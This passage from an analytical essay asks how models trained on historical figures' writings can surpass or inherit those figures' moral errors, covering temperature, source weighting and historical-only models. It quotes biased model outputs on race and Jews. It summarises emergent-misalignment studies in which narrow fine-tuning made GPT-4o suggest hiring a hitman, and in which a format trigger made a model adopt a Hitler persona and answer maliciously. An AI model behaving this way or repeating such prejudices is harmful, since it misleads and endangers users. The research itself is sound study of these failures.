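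*R*(model) = [*R*(expert 1) + … + *R*(expert *k*)] / *k* ≤ max *R*(expert *i*).

A model that scores the average of its experts' scores can't outscore the best expert (Proposition 1), because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. If three experts score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the model scores 0.6, and its developer would have done better to train it on the best expert alone.

### Why the most probable answer can do better

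The calculation assumes that the model answers in proportion to its probabilities. But the software that picks an answer can also favour the more probable ones. It usually does this by raising each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescaling the results to add up to one. The number *τ* is called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they were, and a temperature close to zero makes the model give its most probable answer almost every time, which is low-temperature sampling. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula that has the same effect near zero.)

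Proposition 2 is that the model beats its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would beat that expert by always giving its most probable answer. This is because the model's score approaches the score of its most probable answers as the temperature falls to zero, so if that score is above the best expert's, the model's score is too once the temperature is low enough. So whether low-temperature sampling helps depends on how often the most probable answer is a good one.

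Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among the experts. The winner can be an answer that no expert usually gives. Suppose two writers discuss what should happen to a man who can't pay his debts. One recommends prison 60 per cent of the time and repayment in instalments 40 per cent. The other recommends cancelling the debt 60 per cent of the time and instalments 40 per cent. In the mixture, prison and cancellation each get 30 per cent and instalments get 40. If instalments are the best answer, each writer scores 0.4, while the model scores 1 at a temperature near zero.

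Low temperature can even improve on a single expert (Proposition 3). For example, someone who knows the right answer but picks one of four answers at random 40 per cent of the time will give the right answer 70 per cent of the time and each wrong one 10 per cent of the time. A model that always gives this person's most probable answer is always right. The rule in *What Broke & Why* is therefore false for a demonstrator who makes random slips.

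However, Jefferson suspected for decades that black people were inferior, so the suspicion was not a random slip. A model trained only on Jefferson's writing would probably express it more consistently at a low temperature, because it would be his most probable answer.

### Experts who each know one subject

Proposition 4 is the result closest to the proposal. It divides the questions into areas, one for each expert. Each expert is always right in their own area and guesses in the others, with each possible answer equally likely.

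Take three experts, three issues and four possible answers to each question. Anna is the expert on slavery, Ben on votes for women and Clara on the treatment of animals. On slavery, their probabilities combine like this:

| Answer about slavery | Anna | Ben | Clara | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each of the three wrong answers | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

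The other two issues work the same way with the names exchanged. Each expert's average score is (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.5. The model also scores 0.5 if it samples answers in proportion to its probabilities, as Proposition 1 requires. But on every issue the right answer is three times as probable as any wrong one, so the model scores 1 if it always gives its most probable answer.

The temperature doesn't have to be extremely low. At *τ* = 0.5 the right answer is nine times as probable as each wrong one, and the model is right 75 per cent of the time. At *τ* = 0.25 it is right about 96 per cent of the time. The test only has to include questions from at least two of the areas, because Anna would already have a perfect score on a test about slavery alone.

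With unlimited data, this works for any number of experts. With 100 experts and 100 issues, the right answer gets a probability of 0.2575 and each wrong answer gets 0.2475, because only one expert knows the answer and the other 99 guess. Such a small lead is hard to detect in practice. A developer would need about 20,000 answers to the same question before a lead of one percentage point was twice its standard error.

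Moral blindness is also worse than random guessing. The suffragist, for example, defends slavery every time. When the two reformers are the only sources, slavery and votes for women each end in a tie, which a low temperature can't break. Suppose the developer adds a third reformer who is right about slavery and votes for women but defends child labour, which the other two oppose. Each reformer is now right on two of the three issues, and the right answer has a two-to-one majority on every issue. The most probable answer is therefore always right, even though none of the reformers' errors are random.

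So failings can be completely consistent and still cancel out, as long as different people have different ones. They don't cancel out when most of the experts make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 language models voted on legal questions and scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. The vote scored lower because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

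*REALM* (2026) is a method for fine-tuning a model on labels from annotators of unknown quality. It treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a uniformly random guess, and uses this assumption to estimate each annotator's expertise without any information about which labels are correct. It requires only a record of who supplied each label, and a developer working with historical texts usually knows who wrote them. But the method could overrate a person whose errors match other people's, since shared errors don't look like random guesses.

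### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where good play has an accepted measure. Their data came from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained one small language model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300 and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers gave them no board, rules or player ratings. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

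At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. No model outperformed the players it was trained on without a low temperature.

The researchers explain both results by the diversity of players' mistakes. A weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the good moves get the most votes. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves varied most in games by players rated up to 1000 and least in those by players rated up to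 1500, as the explanation predicts.

That evidence comes mostly from openings and endgames, because few middlegame positions recur. Another possible explanation is that 1500, roughly where all three models finished, is as well as a model of that size can play without seeing the board. Training a larger model on the same games would help decide between the two explanations.

The gains were concentrated in a few positions. In 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose the best move 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6. Zhang and colleagues point out that all of these gains come from removing errors. The gains don't show that a model can find a solution that no human expert could have devised.

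Voting also works less well on hard problems. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), a small language model attempted 29,434 problems eight times each. Of the 9,218 problems where its most common answer came up at most six times, 28 per cent had no answer that came up at least four times. When an answer did, it was right 69 per cent of the time. Voting therefore produced the right answer to about half of these harder problems, compared with nearly four fifths of the whole set. These were repeated attempts by one model rather than answers from different people, but the results suggest that the most probable answer is least reliable on the problems where a better method would help most.

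### Three ways of surpassing the sources

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can do better than everyone it learned from.

In *skill denoising*, which Zhang and colleagues found in chess, all the experts answer the same kinds of question, and their errors cancel because each person makes different ones. In *skill selection*, the model follows the expert who knows about each question, so it answers questions about codes like a cryptographer and questions about treaties like a lawyer. In *skill generalization*, the model combines knowledge from several experts into an answer that none of them had. For example, deciding whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal might require both a cryptographer's knowledge and a lawyer's.

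The reformers' two-to-one majorities are an example of denoising. Following the abolitionist on slavery and the suffragist on the vote is selection. Deciding who owns the freed woman's pay requires generalization, because neither reformer has the complete answer.

### When experts write about what they know

Proposition 4 assumes that each expert answers every question equally often. Real people write more about some subjects than others, and if they write mostly about what they understand, this helps the model. Abreu and colleagues give a condition for two experts, *a* and *b*. For a question *x*, let *g*ₐ be the probability that a text about *x* came from *a*, and let *g*_b = 1 − *g*ₐ be the probability that it came from *b*. Let *r*ₐ and *r*_b be the experts' average rewards on that question. A perfect imitator at ordinary temperature then gets

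*g*ₐ*r*ₐ + *g*_b*r*_b.

Subtracting *r*ₐ leaves *g*_b(*r*_b − *r*ₐ), which is how far the model is ahead of expert *a* on that question. To transcend both experts, the model has to be ahead of each of them on average over the test questions:

average of *g*_b(*r*_b − *r*ₐ) > 0 (the model beats *a*)

average of *g*ₐ(*r*ₐ − *r*_b) > 0 (the model beats *b*)

Adding the two inequalities gives the condition:

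average of (*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b) > 0.

In words, each expert must tend to write more than the other on the questions where they are the better guide.

Suppose the abolitionist wrote 90 per cent of the text about slavery and the suffragist 90 per cent of the text about the vote. The model is right 90 per cent of the time on each issue, while each reformer is right on only one, so the model transcends them even at ordinary temperature. At a low temperature it is always right. In the original example the reformers wrote equal amounts on both issues, so *g*ₐ − *g*_b was zero and the condition failed.

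The condition is necessary for transcendence but not sufficient, because a large gain over one expert can outweigh a loss to the other when the inequalities are added. Imagine two issues that come up equally often. Expert *a* scores 0.9 on both, while *b* scores 0.1 on the first and 0.7 on the second. Expert *a* wrote 80 per cent of the text on the first issue, and *b* wrote 80 per cent of the text on the second. The condition holds:

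½ (0.8 × 0.6) + ½ (0.2 × −0.6) = 0.18 > 0.

But the model scores 0.74 on each issue, which is better than *b*'s average of 0.4 and worse than *a*'s 0.9. Expert *a* is better than *b* on every issue, so giving *b* any weight can only lower the model's score at ordinary temperature. Anyone using this result should therefore check that the model beats each expert separately.

Cunningham had already argued that language models work well only because people tend to write about what they know. He noted that this also makes a model answer questions about astrology as an astrologer would. On subjects such as conspiracy theories, the people who write most may be the least accurate, and a model that imitates them will then give worse answers than an average person would.

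Moral writers don't always keep to what they understand either. Stanton spoke repeatedly of the supposed ignorance of black and immigrant voters, and Bentham never published his argument against punishing sex between men. A model can't follow someone's insight on a subject if other people wrote most of the text about that subject.

### Tests with invented facts

To test the three modes, Abreu and colleagues invented roughly 54,500 facts about some 25,000 fictional people, places and other things, so that no existing model could already know them. They then simulated experts who knew some of the facts and believed false versions of others, in which a different person or place replaced the right one. They turned the experts' beliefs into simple paragraphs, fine-tuned an existing model on these, and asked it to complete sentences about the true facts.

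In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy was close to that of the individual experts at temperature 1.

Experts who knew so little could produce such an accurate model because each question had many possible wrong answers. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 were scattered over many wrong ones. Many moral questions have fewer possible answers. If 80 people out of 100 are wrong about whether women should vote, all 80 give the same answer, so the most common answer is wrong.

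For the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas, and each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts, concentrated in certain areas. A setting called *α* determined how closely the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who was right about a share *s* of an area wrote down each fact there with probability

*αs* + (1 − *α*).

An expert might be right about 90 per cent of a familiar area and 5 per cent of an unfamiliar one. When *α* is 1, the expert writes down those same percentages of the facts in each area. When *α* is 0.8, the expert writes down 92 per cent of the facts in the familiar area and 24 per cent in the unfamiliar one. That is nearly five times as much about the unfamiliar area, and most of it is wrong.

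Accuracy rose as *α* increased from 0.8 to 1. With enough experts writing mostly within their expertise, accuracy was nearly perfect, even though each expert knew very little. This suggests that a developer could gain a lot by leaving out what an exemplar wrote on subjects the exemplar understood poorly, if the developer can identify them.

### Joining what different experts know

The generalization test used two-step questions. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The model had to say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. To teach it this kind of question, the researchers included in its training data 80,000 two-step facts for which a single expert knew both steps. They then tested it on facts whose two steps were known by different experts.

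The model got 34 per cent of these right, against 20 per cent for a baseline that guessed the most common answer of the right type. It knew almost all of the single facts but had trouble combining them. More varied wording in the training paragraphs raised the score to 37 per cent. Training the model to write out the intermediate step before its answer raised it much further, to over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because at least one expert knew each step the model now writes down.

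They also offer a theory of when a model will learn to join facts. The theory assumes that training favors the simplest rule that fits the data. The model could memorize every two-step fact separately, or it could store each single fact once and combine them as needed, which adds a fixed amount of complexity. Combining is simpler when the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than that amount.

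Suppose ten facts lead to a place (each might name a person who died there) and ten more lead on from it. These 20 facts make 10 × 10 = 100 two-step facts. If two experts each know five facts of each kind, each can supply 5 × 5 = 25 two-step examples, for a total of 50. Combining is then the simpler rule as long as its extra complexity is below 30. If the same facts are spread over ten experts who each know one of each kind, there are only ten examples, and memorizing them is simpler. So a model may learn to join facts more easily from a few people with some breadth than from many narrow specialists.

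The theory seems too optimistic about real models. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, which should have favoured combining unless combining had a very large overhead. But the model failed on most of the questions when it had to answer directly.

In the case of the freed woman's pay, the abolitionist can supply the principle that a freed person owns what she earns, and the suffragist the principle that a wife's property is her own. A model that writes out both before answering is more likely to reach the right conclusion. The facts in the experiment never conflicted, but moral considerations often do, and a model then has to weigh them as well as combine them.

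### Training past the teachers

A newer method goes beyond imitation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, trained one copy of a small language model on mathematics and another on programming, using a computer to check which answers to reward. The two copies then served as teachers for the original model. After fine-tuning on their answers, the original model averaged 44.3 per cent on four mathematics tests, compared with 46.0 for the mathematics teacher, and 60.8 per cent on three programming tests, compared with 61.2 for the programming teacher.

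The researchers then had the student exaggerate what each teacher had learned. For each step of an answer, their method compares the probability the teacher gives it with the probability the original model gave it, and aims for

log(student) = log(teacher) + (*λ* − 1)[log(teacher) − log(original)].

When *λ* is 1, the student copies the teacher. The researchers used 1.25, which moves the student a quarter further from the original model, in the same direction as the teacher. If the original model gave a step a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the student's target is 0.4 × 2^0.25, or about 0.48, before rescaling. The student scored 47.7 per cent in mathematics and 62.0 in programming, beating both specialists in their own fields.

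Performance sometimes fell when *λ* was raised further, to 1.5, and *REOPD* (2026) warns that a fixed amount of exaggeration can make training unstable or lead the student to exploit flaws in the reward.

The method depends on the teachers' changes being mostly improvements, which the checked answers made likely. Fine-tuning a model on the abolitionist's works would change it in more than one way, and exaggerating those changes could strengthen its opposition to women voting as well as to slavery.

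## Choosing and weighting the texts

People's failings cancel out when they differ, but historical figures often shared theirs. On issues outside their own cause, many of them repeated what the people around them believed. A model that follows the majority of such figures learns the conventional views of their time, so a developer has to choose and weight the texts to prevent this.

### Three reformers and one convention

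Suppose that Anna is again right about slavery, Ben about votes for women and Clara about the treatment of animals. This time each question has only two answers, the right one and the conventional one, which is wrong. Each reformer is always right about their own cause and right 10 per cent of the time on each of the other two issues. Each reformer's average score is therefore (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4.

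If each reformer wrote a third of the text on every issue, the model gives the right answer about slavery a probability of

⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.1 = 0.4,

and the conventional answer gets the other 0.6. The same happens on the other two issues. A model that answers in proportion to its probabilities scores 0.4, exactly as well as each reformer. A low temperature, which helped so much in the earlier examples, is now a disaster. The conventional answer is the more probable one on every issue, so a model that always gives its most probable answer scores 0.

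The errors have this effect because they fall on the same wrong answer. If Ben and Clara had spread their errors evenly over three different wrong answers, the right answer would still be the most probable.

A developer can change the result by changing whose texts the model reads. Let *g* be the share of the text on an issue that comes from the reformer who is right about it. The remaining share, 1 − *g*, comes from people who are right 10 per cent of the time. The probability of the right answer is then

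*g* × 1 + (1 − *g*) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9*g*.

If *g* is the same for all three issues, this is also the model's average score under ordinary sampling. It beats each reformer's 0.4 when

0.1 + 0.9*g* > 0.4, which means *g* > 1/3.

This agrees with the selection condition, since each reformer has to write more than an equal share on the issue they understand. For the most probable answer to be right, the right answer needs more than half of the probability:

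0.1 + 0.9*g* > 0.5, which means *g* > 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

Between the two thresholds, lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate. At *g* = 0.4, the model is right 46 per cent of the time under ordinary sampling, which is better than any of the reformers, but its most probable answer is always wrong.

Adding more exemplars doesn't solve the problem. With ten reformers, ten causes and equal shares, only a tenth of the text on each issue comes from the person who is right about it, and the probability of the right answer falls to 0.19. The second threshold depends on how often the others are right. If they are right with probability *e*, the most probable answer is right when

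*g* > (0.5 − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

This is one half if the others are never right and one third if they are right a quarter of the time.

### Consistent errors in trained models

Real training doesn't follow the arithmetic exactly. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions. In one version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. When right and wrong solutions were equally common, the models showed no preference for the right ones, even at about 3 billion parameters.

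If Anna, Ben and Clara contribute equal amounts of text, 40 per cent of the solutions are right. At that share, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72 per cent of comparisons. When 20 per cent were right, it did so in 90 per cent. An ideal learner would have preferred the false solution every time at either share. Actual training therefore seems to make the threshold less sharp, but the model still favours the majority most of the time.

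Random errors did less harm than errors that followed one rule. When correct and incorrect solutions were equally common in the training data, the largest of the main group of models, with 86 million parameters, solved 53 per cent of new problems after training on random errors and 36 per cent after training on errors that followed one rule. Correct solutions had only a modest advantage over random errors, though, receiving 59 per cent of the probability, compared with the 50 per cent they would have received from a model that merely copied the frequencies.

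Moral arguments differ from these problems because some are visibly better than others, and a large model may learn the difference. One consistent false rule did fare somewhat worse, but Krestnikov couldn't explain why that rule was different. It would be unwise to count on a model learning that a convention is wrong when most of its texts accept it.

How a text is written also affects what a model learns from it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when training texts conflict, language models favour claims from formal texts with few spelling errors. They attribute this to models learning to favour features that usually accompany agreement with most of the data. This could reduce the influence of a dissenter's rough pamphlet, or a formerly enslaved person's testimony in a poor scan, even if the developer gives it a fair share of the training text. Correcting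 spelling and scanning errors is an easy precaution.

### What reformers leave behind

Reformers tend to write most about their own cause, and this alone can be enough. If Anna, Ben and Clara write equal amounts, and each devotes half of their writing to their own cause and a quarter to each of the other two, *g* is one half on every issue, so the most probable answer is always right.

However, some figures, including Stanton and Gandhi, also wrote at length in defence of their errors. A developer who trained a model on everything Mill wrote, including his dispatches on India, would be using a great deal of text on colonial administration and one short book on the equality of women. Such texts lower *g* and also contain arguments for the failing.

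If a figure never wrote about an issue, the model learns about it from the figures who did. This helps when the silent figure would have repeated the conventional view. For example, if Anna and Ben never mention animals, all the text about animals comes from Clara. But it hurts when the silent figure is the one with the insight, as with the argument that Bentham never published.

Counting passages by topic can also overestimate *g*, because conventions also appear as assumptions in texts about other subjects. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that in a model trained on Victorian texts, the word "progress" lies close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In a modern model, it lies close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine". A developer who removed Victorian passages about empire would miss many of the assumptions about empire in essays on progress.

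Editions can also distort the shares. A famous speech that appears in twenty anthologies counts twenty times unless someone removes the copies. Modern editors also add notes and introductions, from which the model may learn what people now think of the author. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a collection of Chinese books written before 1840, in which one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. An earlier version of the collection dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, and so assigned the writer Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Editorial notes may do no harm in a finished assistant, but they make it impossible to tell what the model learned from the exemplar.

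### Ways of changing the mix

Suppose that Anna left only 100 passages, 80 of them about slavery. Ben and Clara each left 1,000 passages, of which 100 are about slavery and mostly conventional. The developer's choices then have these results for questions about slavery:

| Choice | Share *g* from people who are right | Right under ordinary sampling | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the texts as they are | 80 of 280 (0.29) | 36% | Wrong |
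| Give the three equal weight on this issue | 1/3 | 40% | Wrong |
| Give the three equal weight over all their writings | 800 of 1,000 (0.80) | 82% | Right |
| Count Anna's passages on slavery three times | 240 of 440 (0.55) | 59% | Right |
| Leave out Ben's and Clara's passages on slavery | 80 of 80 (1.00) | 100% | Right |
| Add 100 passages by people who had been enslaved | 180 of 380 (0.47) | 53% | Right |

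The last row assumes that people who had been enslaved are always right about slavery.

There are two ways to treat the three authors equally. Giving them equal weight on each issue discards the useful fact that Anna wrote mainly about what she understood. Giving them equal weight over all their writings preserves that fact, and makes each of Anna's passages count ten times. The second method also doesn't require the developer to know who was right, so it is a sensible default for issues that are still open. However, it works only if people write most about what they understand, and an author with an obsession would get the same benefit as one with an insight.

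Weighting by issue gives more control, but the developer must first mark who was right. The procedure is simple, since the training software only has to show the model some passages more often than others. Liu used similar weighting to balance kinds of literature, repeating the oldest Chinese texts up to two and a half times and halving the weight of the religious canons. Much heavier repetition is risky with a small archive, because a model trained on Lay's one book fifty times may learn to recite it without learning to apply its reasons.

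Leaving texts out has the largest effect in the table, and it is the obvious choice for something like Mill's dispatches. Removing part of a single work, such as Las Casas's 1516 petition, is harder, and his later confession makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know what he was confessing. A model that was never trained on a defence of slavery may also be poor at answering one. When every passage on an issue is removed, the model's answers still aren't neutral, because they draw on the rest of its training text, including what the author's other writings suggest about the author.

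### Adding critics and the people who were wronged

A developer who adds critics' writing can keep the original texts. In the example, just over 80 added passages would be enough to make the right answer the most probable one. People who suffered the wrong also know facts that its defenders left out. When an issue is unsettled, a developer can include their testimony without first deciding who is right.

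However, putting a criticism beside the error doesn't show the model which is right. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a test with 59 passages of European Union law that the authorities had published with an error and later corrected. Five language models saw both versions of each passage and had to pick the one that applied. Without labels, the four larger models picked whichever version came second in 82 to 95 per cent of cases. When each version had a dated label identifying it as the original or the correction, the five models together picked the correction 92.9 per cent of the time.

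Those labels were in the question, so the test doesn't show whether labels in training texts would work as well. Adding them would still take little work. A note above Las Casas's 1516 petition could give its date and say that he later condemned the trade he had asked for. Banneker's letter could follow the passage of Jefferson's *Notes* that it bears on, with a line explaining who each man was.

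Labels that describe the writer also help models keep different points of view apart. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write as someone in a given historical setting would have written. One question is about how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A colonial commission of 1882 gave Macaulay most of the credit, while the Indian historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had taken the lead and founded the Hindu College long before. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 descriptions of the wrong writers, its score on writing tasks fell from 68 to 54 out of 100.

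These critics are hard to find because the people an exemplar overlooked often could not publish. *Chronologic* started with random books from Harvard's library, then deliberately searched for books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. Court records preserve the words of some people who never wrote a book, but they are scarce too. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, make up 0.07 per cent of one historical collection of 54 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models read). The Africans whom colonists shipped to the Caribbean in Las Casas's lifetime left almost nothing in their own words.

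Critics of one wrong have conventional views on other issues, so a developer who adds everything a critic wrote raises *g* on one issue but may lower it on several others. It is usually better to add only what the critic wrote about the wrong in question.

### Models trained only on old texts

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on historical texts alone. They wanted to study the past, so they didn't select texts for good moral judgement. Their models therefore show what happens when a few people's insights make up a tiny share of the text.

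Talkie, the largest documented language model trained on historical texts, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on the 54-billion-token collection that includes the Old Bailey records, with texts from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 per cent of that collection comes from Harvard's library. An author who left five million words would supply about a hundredth of one per cent of it.

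In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, on twelve moral topics from old opinion polls. They turned each topic into an unfinished sentence, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", and each model completed it with a one-word verdict and then gave a reason. The researchers sampled each answer 25 times and generally used the most common side, so the results are close to what a low temperature would give.

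The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve topics. Yakura and colleagues print Talkie's own answer on three:

- The death penalty for murder is "justifiable", because murder is such a dreadful crime.
- Striking or spanking a misbehaving child is "justifiable", because it prevents worse behaviour.
- Marriage between a man and a woman of different races is "unsuccessful", because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

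The other nine topics were paid work for married women, contraception, euthanasia, abortion, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying guns, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher. The paper gives only the overall comparison for these, so it doesn't show which side Talkie's answers supported on each. Repeated samples on spanking and euthanasia included answers on both sides.

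The researchers chose topics that people dispute, so the figure of ten out of twelve doesn't estimate how far Talkie differs from a modern model on moral questions in general. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early samples, and the researchers then made it choose. To check Talkie, they compared its answers on eight of the topics with the earliest polls available, and most respondents agreed with it on five. Those polls date from 1936 to 1969, so they are only a rough guide to opinion before 1931.

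The answer about marriage is nevertheless what the example of the three reformers predicts. Arguments for racial equality had been in print for generations, and Talkie's training data very probably included some of them, but it repeated the convention. Like Jefferson, it also seems to have learned the principle without applying it. Members of the public who talked to Talkie in the same study often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups by another standard.

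Other historical models also reproduce the prejudices of their texts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on texts from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters continued with the antisemitic stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, with 349 million parameters, wrote what looked like a dispassionate population study, with invented and contradictory figures. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. A developer who tested only neutral prompts could therefore miss a prejudice that a more pointed prompt would reveal.

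None of these models reflects only its own period. A few later texts got past Talkie's filters, so it can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. Its makers also used Claude models to judge its replies and to practise conversation with it, which may have made it sound more modern. Luo and colleagues traced an answer from TypewriterLM about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to later volumes of a series that the catalogue dated by its first year. They warn that values from after 1913 are hard to detect, because finding them requires asking the right questions and judging the answers.

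### What such models can show about one person

A historical model blends its authors together. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, although its training texts run to the end of 1930. When asked about themselves, the copies overwhelmingly described men, many of them in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Breen thinks a conversation with a simulated Abraham Lincoln about his private reasons for emancipation would just be historical fiction, because a model has no access to the thoughts of the people whose words it learned from.

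Talkie isn't especially good at adopting a particular point of view either. In the *Chronologic* tests, it scored 33 out of 100 when it had to write as a given kind of person, while the modern model GPT-5.6 scored 72. When Underwood and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to authentic passages, Talkie did best of the seven models they compared. It has learned how people of the period wrote, but it may not be able to tell them apart.

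Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a modern model, by contrast, didn't write in the style of a period when shown examples of its prose. After fine-tuning on such prose, the model's output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. Even a convincing imitation of Mill's style would be weak evidence that a model had learned his judgement.

Historical models are more useful for studying an exemplar's contemporaries. A developer who isn't sure whether an exemplar's moral error was widely shared could ask a model trained on texts from the same decades about the same issue. If the model nearly always gives the exemplar's answer, the error was probably common, at least among people who published. Other exemplars from the period are then likely to share it, and the developer should look for critics of it.

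Talkie and TypewriterLM can't show what share of the text on an issue must come from an exemplar for the exemplar's insight to be the model's most probable answer. Luo and colleagues didn't study how the mixture of sources affected their model. To find out, someone would have to train several models on the same period texts, with the exemplar's writings making up 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the text on the issue, and see at what share the most probable answer changes. The thresholds of 1/3 and 4/9 follow from invented figures, so the real ones could be quite different.

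Yakura and colleagues suggest studying one person more closely by continuing a historical model's training on that person's writings up to a certain date, then testing it on what the person wrote later. For Stanton, the training texts would have to end in 1868, before she attacked the Fifteenth Amendment. A researcher would train one copy of the model further on everything she had written by then, leave another copy as it was, and ask both who should vote. If both copies gave answers contemptuous of black and immigrant men, the convention of the time would be enough to explain it. If only the copy trained on Stanton's writings did, the failing was already present in her earlier work, among the arguments for women's rights that a developer would want to keep.

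## Keeping a figure's other views from coming along in training

Suppose a developer deletes every passage in which Stanton disparaged black and immigrant men, and trains a model on the rest of her writing. The hundreds of pages that remain still indicate when she lived, what she had read and whom she expected to agree with her. A language model has already learned from other texts what people like her tended to believe, so it may fill in the views that the developer removed.

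### How one habit brings others with it

The best-known evidence for this is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave malicious or harmful answers to ordinary questions 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50 per cent. For example, when a user complained about their husband, the fine-tuned GPT-4o suggested hiring a hitman.

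In one control experiment, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The model trained on these answers did not become broadly malicious. Since the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers made the difference.

The persona selection model explains the difference. Someone who writes security holes for a teacher is only being helpful, so training on that code doesn't point to a malicious character. Marks and colleagues also give an example closer to the historical figures. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Archaic bird names are good evidence of when a writer lived, even though they are unrelated to the number of states.

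An exemplar's other views could come along in the same way. Suppose a model's replies are 90 per cent likely to come from a present-day character, who supports votes for women 99 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent likely to come from an abolitionist of the 1840s, who supports them 20 per cent of the time. The model therefore supports votes for women in about 91 per cent of its replies. Next it trains on a passage against slavery, written in period prose, that doesn't mention women. The abolitionist is 20 times as likely as the present-day character to have written it, so the odds on the abolitionist rise from 1:9 to 20:9, and support for votes for women falls to about 45 per cent. A second such passage, if it counts as independent evidence, lowers support to 22 per cent.

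Training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but an experiment using facts about a real person had a similar result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions whose harmless answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. When a question came in the same unusual format as those 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of its answers to general questions were malicious or harmful.

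Hitler is exceptionally easy to recognize, and the 90 questions were chosen to point to him, but Jefferson and Gandhi are also easy to recognize. A model that can identify Jefferson from his prose has already learned from thousands of other books that he enslaved people, and deleting pages from the fine-tuning set doesn't remove that knowledge. Lay may be safer because he left only one book and is much less famous.

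### Political views from economics and music

Insecure code and Hitler's biography both point to bad characters, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested unobjectionable material. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and they didn't mention parties or politicians. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked the copies about other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and culture.

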